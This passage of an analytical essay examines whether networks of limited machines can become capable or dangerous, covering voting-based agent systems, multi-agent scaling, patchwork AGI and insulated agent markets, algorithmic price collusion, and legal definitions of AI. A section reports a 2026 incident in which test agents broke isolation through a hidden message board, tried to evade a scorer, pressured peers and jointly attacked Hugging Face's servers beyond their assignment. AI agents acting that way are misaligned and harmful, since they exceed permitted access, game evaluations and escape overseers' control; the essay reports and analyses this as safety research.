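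Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such responses tended to come from confused reasoning.

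If one call is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer for it to compete with, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. With p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy they found for shorter responses, the results for the whole puzzle are:

| Required lead k | Chance of no mistake in 1,048,575 moves |
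|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The lead in votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task many times longer needs just a few more votes per step. Small steps are essential. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

The system solved the puzzle without error, although some errors in individual votes were correlated. The model had far more trouble with a few moves than with the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding badly formatted responses instead of repairing them made these double errors less common.

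The experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a plan, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They acknowledge that a short, ordinary program solves the puzzle. Every move also had one right answer, which the system could recognise by exact matching, while few decisions in running a hospital have an answer that can be recognised this way. A more general version, in which some agents divide the task and others vote on the division, gave promising early results at multiplying long numbers.

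Limiting AI to non-intelligent tools would rule out gpt-4.1-mini itself, so the experiment can't show that non-intelligent machines add up to an intelligent one. It does show that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The voting would work just as well with simpler machines, because the formula depends only on how often each machine is right.

Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in "smashing intelligence into a million pieces", because people can inspect each small step, restrict what each agent knows, and use small models that are less likely to cause trouble by themselves. But they also think today's models have nearly all the raw intelligence needed to build superintelligent systems. If they are right on both counts, their method may well be safer than one enormous model, but a regulator who checked only the pieces would not know what the whole could do.

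### When a group does better than one agent

In most work the steps don't come ready-made, and dividing a job has costs of its own. A team from Google and MIT measured them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine language models from three companies on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

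- agents that work alone, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them
- agents under a coordinator that hands out work and checks it
- agents that debate with each other as equals
- a mixture of coordinator and debate

The groups and the single agent had the same prompts, tools and total computation, so any gain had to come from how the groups were organised.

| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
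|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

(The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81 per cent in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.)

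Overall, the groups did 0.3 per cent worse on average than one agent. They did well at financial analysis because one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings. In *Minecraft*, however, each action depends on the one before. A single agent can build a certain kind of wall in three actions, but the coordinated groups assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see. The groups used their budget on messages, and every message left out some of what its sender knew.

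Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This suggests groups will lose some of their advantage on any given task as single models improve, though people will presumably then attempt harder tasks.

Checking also seemed to matter. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in groups whose agents worked alone, and by 4.4 in groups with a coordinator. But the groups' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, and the error measure didn't predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

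The groups had at most four agents, and two of the six task sets used only 20 problems each, so the study can't show what a network of a million agents would do. It is still evidence against the idea that connecting agents automatically makes them more capable. But premise 2 requires a guarantee that a group will never be more capable than its members, and the financial results make that guarantee hard to believe.

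### General intelligence as a collection of services

If groups of specialists can beat a single agent at some tasks, enough specialists might together cover nearly every task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) built a picture of the future of AI on this idea and called it *comprehensive AI services*. A service is a bounded job such as translating a document or recognising a face. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services coordinate others. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passengers mean.

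Drexler argues that developers will build broad systems from specialised parts because such parts work better. For example, a driving program trained only on roads would hardly ever see a child run after a ball, so it would be better prepared if it could consult a separate model of human behaviour trained partly on playgrounds.

The collection is general because it includes services that develop new services. If no existing part could do a task, the development services would build one that could. No single part has to be general, and the finished products don't need to be able to develop anything. For example, a translation program would only translate, and its developers could test it thoroughly before release.

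Drexler thus rejects premise 2 and regards this as good news, since people could have the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent. The parts he describes may be far better than any person at their own jobs, so the strict proposal would forbid many of them. He also worries that closely coupled services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and he sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems by which developers could tell when this had happened.

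Six years later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the same picture as a warning. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that AGI may first arrive as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that is general although none of its members is. Their reason is partly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper specialists and then need *routers*, programs that send each job to the specialist with the right skills or tools. If no specialist can do a job, agents can divide it and delegate the pieces. Shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let programs from different makers find and use each other's abilities. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves.

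They give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find the trends, and A combines the results. They say none of the four could have produced the report alone.

This is close to the financial analysis that Kim and colleagues tested, where division of labour clearly helped. But agents B, C and D in the example may lack tools more than intelligence. With a search engine and a way to run code, A might manage a passable report by itself.

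Tomašev and colleagues also expect digital agents to coordinate better than people do. The agents can exchange information very fast, and many may be copies of one model, so their aims would be less likely to conflict. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the speed, because their groups used 58 to 515 per cent more computation than a single agent to reach comparable performance. Copies also tend to share their mistakes, so a patchwork of them might be unusually united but more likely to go wrong everywhere at once.

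The patchwork might form gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better router. It might not need a router if agents can hire each other directly. It could include people, provided that the network sets the goals and gives them only narrow jobs. Since there may be no clear moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues suggest three signs to watch for: groups routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, over a wide enough range of subjects; new partnerships keep producing new abilities; and some agents settle into a stable cluster that exchanges unusually large amounts of information.

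This is still a hypothesis, and Tomašev and colleagues present it as a claim about large future networks. Adding agents today brings roughly no gain on average, which is some evidence that limited machines won't easily combine into a capable whole.

### Whether switching amounts to thinking

Bundy doubts that narrow systems would add up to general intelligence. He considers a "big switch" that directs each task to the right narrow system, but reports a general view that this is inadequate, because people routinely combine several kinds of thinking on one problem. Someone planning to move a hospital to a new building has to consider lorries, patients, staff and the law together. A switch could send the question to the transport program or the legal program, but neither would detect that the quickest route is too bumpy for a patient on a ventilator.

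The objection is a good one against pure routing but weaker against delegation, where one machine works on the results of another. In the staircase circuit, the AND unit combines the outputs of the OR unit and the NOT-AND unit rather than choosing between them, so the circuit can do something that neither of them could. It is harder to say whether agents that pass messages can combine their knowledge as fully as one mind does. The *Minecraft* results support Bundy's view, since the groups did worst where each step depended on all the earlier ones.

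Even if Bundy is right, limiting AI to non-intelligent tools doesn't make a network of them safe. A network without a unified train of thought might still be able to write malware, move money and persuade people, using a different specialist for each task. The danger then depends on what the network can do, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt have found that testing models individually can miss what they can do in combination.

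### Keeping control of the whole

Aguirre is more hopeful about composites. In *Engineering the future* he recommends systems made of many parts, some AI and some ordinary software, with none of them close to AGI. Only the whole would be general and highly capable, and it would stay "strictly controllable" because people could monitor what the parts send each other. He wants the parts to communicate in formats people understand, even though machines could communicate faster in formats nobody can read. He grants that such systems may take more engineering effort than one enormous neural network, and he wants limits on computing power partly because they would make the modular approach more practical than the single network.

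Aguirre's composite and DeepMind's patchwork have nearly the same structure, so a rule about parts would apply equally to both. But the composite has designers who choose the parts, know how they connect, and can refuse to switch it on. In a patchwork, thousands of companies add agents for their own reasons, and no one is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues make much the same distinction, and worry less about modular systems that a developer builds on purpose, because the developer can include safeguards from the start.

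One proposal for networks that nobody deliberately builds is to have agents trade work in *insulated markets*, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and vital infrastructure. Data would enter through approved channels, and a person would check code, payments and messages before they affected the outside world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it caused harm. Firewalls would stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data. Circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges would slow or halt trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. A small tax on every transaction would discourage agents from flooding each other with requests.

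The market's weak point is what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The market is useful only if its work affects the real world, but any channel that allows this can also allow harm. They concede that a capable network might produce far more requests than people could check, or manipulate the people checking them. This is the old difficulty with approving a tool's plans, and it grows with the number of agents.

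They therefore want several layers of protection, with safety standards for individual agents, monitoring and regulation around the market. They note that this works if the layers fail for different reasons, the same condition voting machines have to meet. Four independent layers that each miss one dangerous event in ten would together miss one in 10,000. If all four have the same blind spot, they could miss as many as one in ten.

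Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks. Agents in a market have to send messages and make payments, which overseers can record and restrict, whereas the thinking of a single huge model happens out of sight. That seems right, as long as the agents stay in the market. An owner has a reason to withdraw an agent that could earn more elsewhere.

Supporters of the strict proposal could accept all of this and repair premise 2 by applying the limit to whole networks as well as to single machines. The repaired rule would forbid the thousand calculators that run a language model, and it would be clear whom to punish because one company owns them all. The rule is much harder to apply when a bank, a shipping firm and a hospital each run a simple program and the three programs exchange data over the internet. Each owner's machine is within the limit, but if the combination exceeds it,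 no single owner built that combination, and possibly none of them knows it exists.

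## How separate programs come to act together

Owners can also profit when their programs act together without any owner having planned it. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each install a program that sets prices. The owners never speak, and neither program contains an instruction to cooperate. If both programs settle on a high price and neither undercuts the other, drivers pay about as much as they would if the owners had secretly agreed to fix the price.

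### Two programs and a table of profits

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market of this kind. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both chose a price at the same moment from a list of 15. The number of units that program i sold was

q_i = x_i / (x_1 + x_2 + 1), where x_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25)

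and its profit was (p_i − 1) × q_i. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. Two sellers who cared only about the current period would end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who sold both products would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits:

| Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
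| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.225 |

In the last row, A undercuts B and earns about 10 per cent more than it did at 1.78. B has the same reason to undercut A. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 1.47 and both earn less.

The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices that the two might have charged in the previous period, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), was its estimate of all future profit from charging price a in situation s, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updated the one cell it had just used:

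Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × (π + δ × max Q(s′, ·))

Here π is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the largest number in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is how much a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today. In the case that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the largest number in the row for s′ is 6.00. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 5.15.

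A program usually charged the price with the highest number in the current row. In period t, it instead picked a price at random with probability e^(−βt). With β at four millionths, that probability is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. The program could not send messages and contained no representation of a rival. It used the other program's price only as one of the two numbers that selected a row.

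Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is now the average profit of each firm once the programs have settled, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M the profit under monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. If both programs charge 1.78, for example, the gain is 0.87.

Over a wide range of settings for α and β, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main case, it was 85 per cent over 1,000 runs. It fell to 64 per cent with three programs and 56 per cent with four, apparently a slower decline than in experiments with human sellers. When δ was 0.35, future profits hardly counted and cooperation made no economic sense. The gain then dropped to 16 per cent, and much of that could have come from the gaps between the 15 prices. This drop is fair evidence that the programs hadn't charged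 high prices just because they were bad at learning.

### What happened after a price cut

Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers defend by punishing anyone who undercuts them. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let both carry on as before. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. In most cases, both were back at their old prices within five to seven periods. Nobody had programmed them to respond this way. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

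Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that this is punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found similarly high prices and the same response to a price cut. Then they forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as if the first program had undercut it.

Once learning stops, the tables no longer change, so each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every possible starting point led to the same final price or the same repeating cycle. The prices set by those programs therefore return to that price or cycle after any disturbance.

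Calvano and colleagues had argued against this reading by pointing out that after a small forced price cut, both prices fall further before they recover. That pattern makes sense as a punishment but would be odd in a system that simply drifted back to rest. The argument works well against the marble comparison but is weaker for a table of 225 rows, because the route back through such a table can go almost anywhere.

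The more damaging result is that the programs could have earned more by pricing differently. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of the pairs, much as in the original experiment. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each rival's fixed table, it earned on average 17.5 per cent more than the program was making. (The figure was 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until they met the original study's test of stability.) The programs had missed these plans because they had almost stopped trying new prices. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues classed the behaviour as genuine collusion, citing the response to price cuts and the way the prices depend on how much future profits count.

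I think the critics are right about the mechanism, at least for these simple programs, but the customer pays the high price either way. If anything, their criticism makes the result more worrying for anyone relying on a limit on intelligence. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also finds that prices can stay high without punishment, so programs may need to be even less sophisticated than the original experiment suggested.

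### How far the result reaches

At a middle setting of α and β, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites evidence from a real market in which prices change about once an hour, and at that rate the programs would take about 97 years to settle.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms can also train their programs in a simulation, which takes a few seconds of computing, before using them. But when they gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level. For petrol sellers whose programs would need 97 years to train, that could still mean nearly a decade of wrong prices. If the programs stop learning before they meet, the profit gain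 doesn't recover at all. On Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's index of prices, where 0 is again competition and 1 monopoly, new partners brought the average down from 0.67 to 0.13.

Faster methods weaken the objection that programs take too long to learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced programs can learn collusive prices much sooner, though only in some runs. Deep Q-learning replaces the table used in simple Q-learning with a neural network, so one result can change the estimates for many similar situations. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes an experiment in which deep Q-learning seemed to learn to collude faster than simple Q-learning but ended with lower profits. When one program of each kind competed, the faster learner exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

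Other objections concern the settings. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, and cites a study in which programs that kept exploring enough did not collude. The programs that colluded learned only from prices they had charged. When programs also work out what they would have earned at every other price, they compete. A firm that knows its customers well could make that calculation, and its program would then learn that undercutting is profitable. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues themselves call collusion between programs a real risk whose seriousness is hard to judge.

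In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations adopted it or when, so they searched each station's price history for an abrupt change in patterns typical of automatic pricing. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread.

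A simple comparison of stations before and after the change could mislead. For instance, a station might buy the software just as a rival across the road closes, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. So the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a chain-wide decision depends much less on conditions on one road.

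In a 2020 working paper from the same study, Assad and colleagues put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent, and only at stations with a competitor nearby. The clearest result came from areas with exactly two stations:

| Stations that adopted the software | Change in the area's margins |
|---|---|
| One of the two | None |
| Both | +28% |

If the software had only helped stations judge demand, those without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits programs that have stopped competing with each other, and it appeared within a few years of the software's arrival, not after 97 years. But we can't tell from margins whether the programs learned to keep prices high or followed a fixed rule that a programmer wrote.

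Either possibility is hard to address under competition law. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, and that the American cases so far have involved one. In one case, people who sold posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply them. If two programs arrive at high prices separately, there is no agreement for a court to find.

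Language models could make collusion easier. A model trained on text about cartels doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that sellers do better when nobody undercuts, and it can send its rival a proposal in words. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, cites research on language models that divide markets between them and on models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text.

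### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed environment meant to keep it apart from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the case with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

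To pass the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to use a particular weakness in its target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given them began to look for ways to cheat. Some of these agents noticed traces of other agents in a software library that they all used. On 8 July, one agent started leaving messages there, and more than 50 others found them within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

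The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read about the test, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how each agent had got its answer. They spent the following days trying to get around this check, which, according to METR, OpenAI had never switched on.

The work soon had something like a management structure. One long-running agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work from this agent, directly or through others. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's use of shared equipment. The signals didn't always work, and some groups broke down in disputes.

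Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. A few looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A lone agent has no reason to run such an experiment, because no other agent could use the result.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent got the same method to work and posted its version on the board. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, bringing the total to about 700. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside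 their assignment. They went ahead because it would help the group, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

METR thinks the group of agents reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. It is less sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report. They also had to rely on AI programs, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds two facts in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI had disclosed separately and the inquiry did not cover. Agents had been using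 unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Another investigator, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

These agents were highly intelligent. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting AI to non-intelligent tools would have ruled them all out. The incident therefore shows what connection adds to intelligence, but it provides almost no evidence about tools such as traffic lights, which would have nothing to communicate even if they had access to a message board.

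The incident is much more relevant to rules that allow intelligent systems but rely on keeping them separate. OpenAI was nominally running thousands of separate machines, but the agents formed a network. The result also seems different from the Google and MIT experiments, in which groups of up to four agents shared a fixed amount of computing and did no better on average than a single agent. The OpenAI incident involved hundreds of agents, mostly copies of one model with the same problem to solve, and the group could make progress even if much of its effort was wasted.

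### Which failures need intelligence

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. When agents fail to cooperate, the failure is *miscoordination* if they have the same goal and *conflict* if they have different goals. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The pricing programs are an example of collusion. The July incident is similar, except that OpenAI wanted its agents to be isolated rather than to compete. The paper is about advanced AI, but simple machines can fail in some of the same ways.

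Programs can miscoordinate without being intelligent. The AWS programs that deleted a database's addresses had the same job and interfered with each other. Intelligence can help prevent miscoordination, since Hammond and colleagues list communication, shared conventions and the ability to model other agents among the possible remedies. The agents at OpenAI invented such conventions within days, but machines below the limit can use only those their designers provide.

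Conflict requires opposed interests, which machines get from their owners. Suppose two farms pump water from the same underground source, and each pump has a float switch that runs it whenever the farm's tank is less than full. In a dry year both farmers would be better off pumping less, but these unintelligent switches keep the pumps running and drain the source. In the flash crash, trading firms' programs withdrew from the market in much the same way, each to protect its own firm. Coercion and extortion, which Hammond and colleagues also count as conflict, are harder for a simple machine because somebody has to choose a threat that the victim will give in to. A person can choose the threat in advance, but the machine can't change it if the victim refuses.

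Collusion is the most complicated case because programs need more to discover how to cooperate than to keep cooperating. Calvano and colleagues' programs discovered high prices through trial-and-error learning, which the limit forbids, but a fixed rule is enough to keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote one by hand, in a table the same size as the ones their programs had learned. It sets a high price unless the rival's last price was below a threshold, in which case it sets the competitive price. If the high price is 1.78, a rival that cuts to 1.60 gains 0.032 for one period. In the next period, it faces the competitive price of 1.47 and earns at most 0.222, which is at least 0.101 less than before the cut.

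This rule does punish, and it involves no learning. Two station owners could each think of it and install it without ever speaking, and their prices could be as high as any that Q-learning produced. The limit would stop programs from discovering collusion by themselves, but owners could still build it in. It would also prevent more elaborate kinds of collusion, such as hidden messages in ordinary text or the recruitment of volunteers in July, because nobody can write those in advance as a fixed rule.

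High petrol prices are far from catastrophic, but the harm could be greater if programs controlled the supply of something people need to live. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The programs held back output, and they held back even more when they had no memory of past actions and so couldn't have punished anyone. If programs like these managed a country's grain during a shortage, people could starve, although a government would probably seize the grain first. The limit might not forbid such a program, since it only averages numbers in a table and picks the largest.

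## Where the line could be drawn

A program that averages numbers in a table and picks the largest could be classed as a calculator or as a learning machine. Premise 3 is that people can settle such cases by drawing a line between intelligent and non-intelligent machines. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several definitions that might work, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same machines.

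Suppose a frozen-food company owns four:

- a thermostat that starts the cooling when its cold store gets too warm
- a route planner that works out the shortest round for its vans
- a pricing program that learns by trial and error, like the ones that arrived at high prices in simulated markets
- a language model that answers typed questions and does nothing else

The fifth case is a network of all four. A short script sends the language model the latest temperatures, routes and sales, along with a question about what the company should do next, and passes the answers to the other three machines as commands. The model still only answers questions, but nobody reads the answers before the machines act on them.

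### A score across every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the machine π. They treat the machine as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
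- μ is an environment, such as a chess game or a cold store, which sends the machine observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the machine can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weight because they think intelligent guessers prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58, which hardly anyone would guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence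 by decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to simplicity.

Nobody can compute the score, because finding K(μ) would mean trying every shorter program to see whether it also describes μ. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can always tell whether a running program will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute and acknowledged that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward. A real test has to use a finite sample of environments, so whoever picks the sample helps decide which machines pass.

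K(μ) also depends on the programming language, because switching languages can add a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for any reasonable language, but even ten bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. That would matter to a company whose product is close to a legal threshold.

The definition can still rank some machines without exact scores. Legg and Hutter put Deep Blue very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the rest. A simple learner ranks higher if it keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, since it can pick up an easy pattern almost anywhere. By the same reasoning, the company's pricing program ranks above its route planner. The thermostat ranks near the bottom but above zero, because some environments reward any action.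 The language model probably ranks highest of the four. Legg and Hutter couldn't say how well a person would do, so a rule against machines "more intelligent than a human" would have no known threshold on this scale.

The ranking is also a poor measure of danger. A program that was excellent at designing pathogens but very bad at everything else would score about as low as Deep Blue.

### Quick learners and walking encyclopedias

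The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the output of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for what each system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new task differs from what it practised. If two cooks with the same experience become equally good at making a soufflé, one after three attempts and the other after three hundred, the first is the more efficient learner. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with schools, where people are more likely to call a fast learner gifted than a "walking encyclopedia".

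The thermostat and the route planner acquire no skills, so by this definition they have no intelligence, even if the planner beats every human dispatcher. The pricing program does learn, but it has very little intelligence, because similar programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle on a price in one experiment.

The language model is harder to place, because developers usually stop changing a model's stored numbers before they release it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a similar efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it uses up while learning. A model that has stopped learning gains no useful structure, so its current efficiency is zero. The paper has a separate measure for what the model has already learned, and it does not conclude that the model has zero intelligence. Language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in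 the question, without changing their stored numbers. Whoever drafted the rule would have to decide whether that counts as acquiring a skill.

If learning during training didn't count as intelligence, a company could train a model for a year, freeze it, and sell it as a non-intelligent tool. But a machine that knows a lot may be more dangerous than one that learns quickly, because someone who wants a chemical weapon needs the recipe, and how quickly the machine learned it doesn't matter to him.

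*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Researchers test for efficient learning with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. It adds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already count as AGI.

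### Many dimensions and no single scale

Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, Bundy describes intelligence as a space with many dimensions, and denies that machines and animals can be ranked on one scale. In his view, AI systems sit at different points in this space from any animal, usually very high on one dimension and at zero on most of the others.

A single threshold then requires a weight for each ability, and the weights determine which systems the law forbids. Suppose the route planner scores 9 out of 10 for routes and 0 for language, while the language model scores 4 and 8. If routes make up 80 per cent of the total, the planner gets 7.2 and the model 4.8, so a limit of 5 forbids only the planner. If language makes up 80 per cent, the planner gets 1.8 and the model 7.2, so the same limit forbids only the model. Legg and Hutter's formula is one choice of weights, so the dispute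 over simplicity would matter to a legislator.

A rule could avoid weighting the dimensions by forbidding any machine that passes the line on even one of them, but that would ban the pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic. A rule that forbade only machines that pass the line on every dimension would allow any machine with a single weakness. Separate limits for separate abilities make more sense, with none for chess and a strict one for designing pathogens. Bundy wants designers to have a duty to build systems that detect when a task is beyond them and warn their users. He doesn't propose a threshold, and this duty requires no general line between intelligent and non-intelligent machines.

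### What European law counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and *infers* from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may adapt after its release, but it doesn't have to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as the element that separates AI from simpler software, which only carries out rules that people wrote. The definition also requires some autonomy, but a program has enough even if somebody types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself. Freezing a model doesn't take it outside the definition, because the Commission considers how developers built a system as well as how it runs.

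The Commission counts all forms of machine learning as AI techniques, and also methods based on logic and encoded knowledge, including search and optimisation. It then excludes several kinds of software:

- long-established methods of optimisation, and programs that merely speed them up
- basic data processing, such as finding every customer who bought something last month
- "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that searches through moves and countermoves and scores positions by a formula people wrote
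- very simple predictors, such as one that takes last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow

The thermostat is therefore outside the definition, and the pricing program and the language model are inside it. The route planner is harder to classify. It searches for the best route, and search is on the list of AI techniques, but finding short routes is also an old optimisation problem with well-established methods. If the planner had learned to predict traffic from past journeys, it would more clearly be AI. The Commission says no exhaustive list is possible, and its guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition covers.

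This uncertainty is tolerable because being an AI system has few consequences by itself. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties depend on what a system is for and what happens if it fails. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI in a home appliance would usually escape the high-risk category if its failure would only cause discomfort or a higher bill. AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently would be high-risk, because a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The same learning thermostat could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on what it is connected to.

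The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it postpones the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and narrows the definition of "safety component". The basic test of what counts as AI appears unchanged.

### Making dangerous systems expensive

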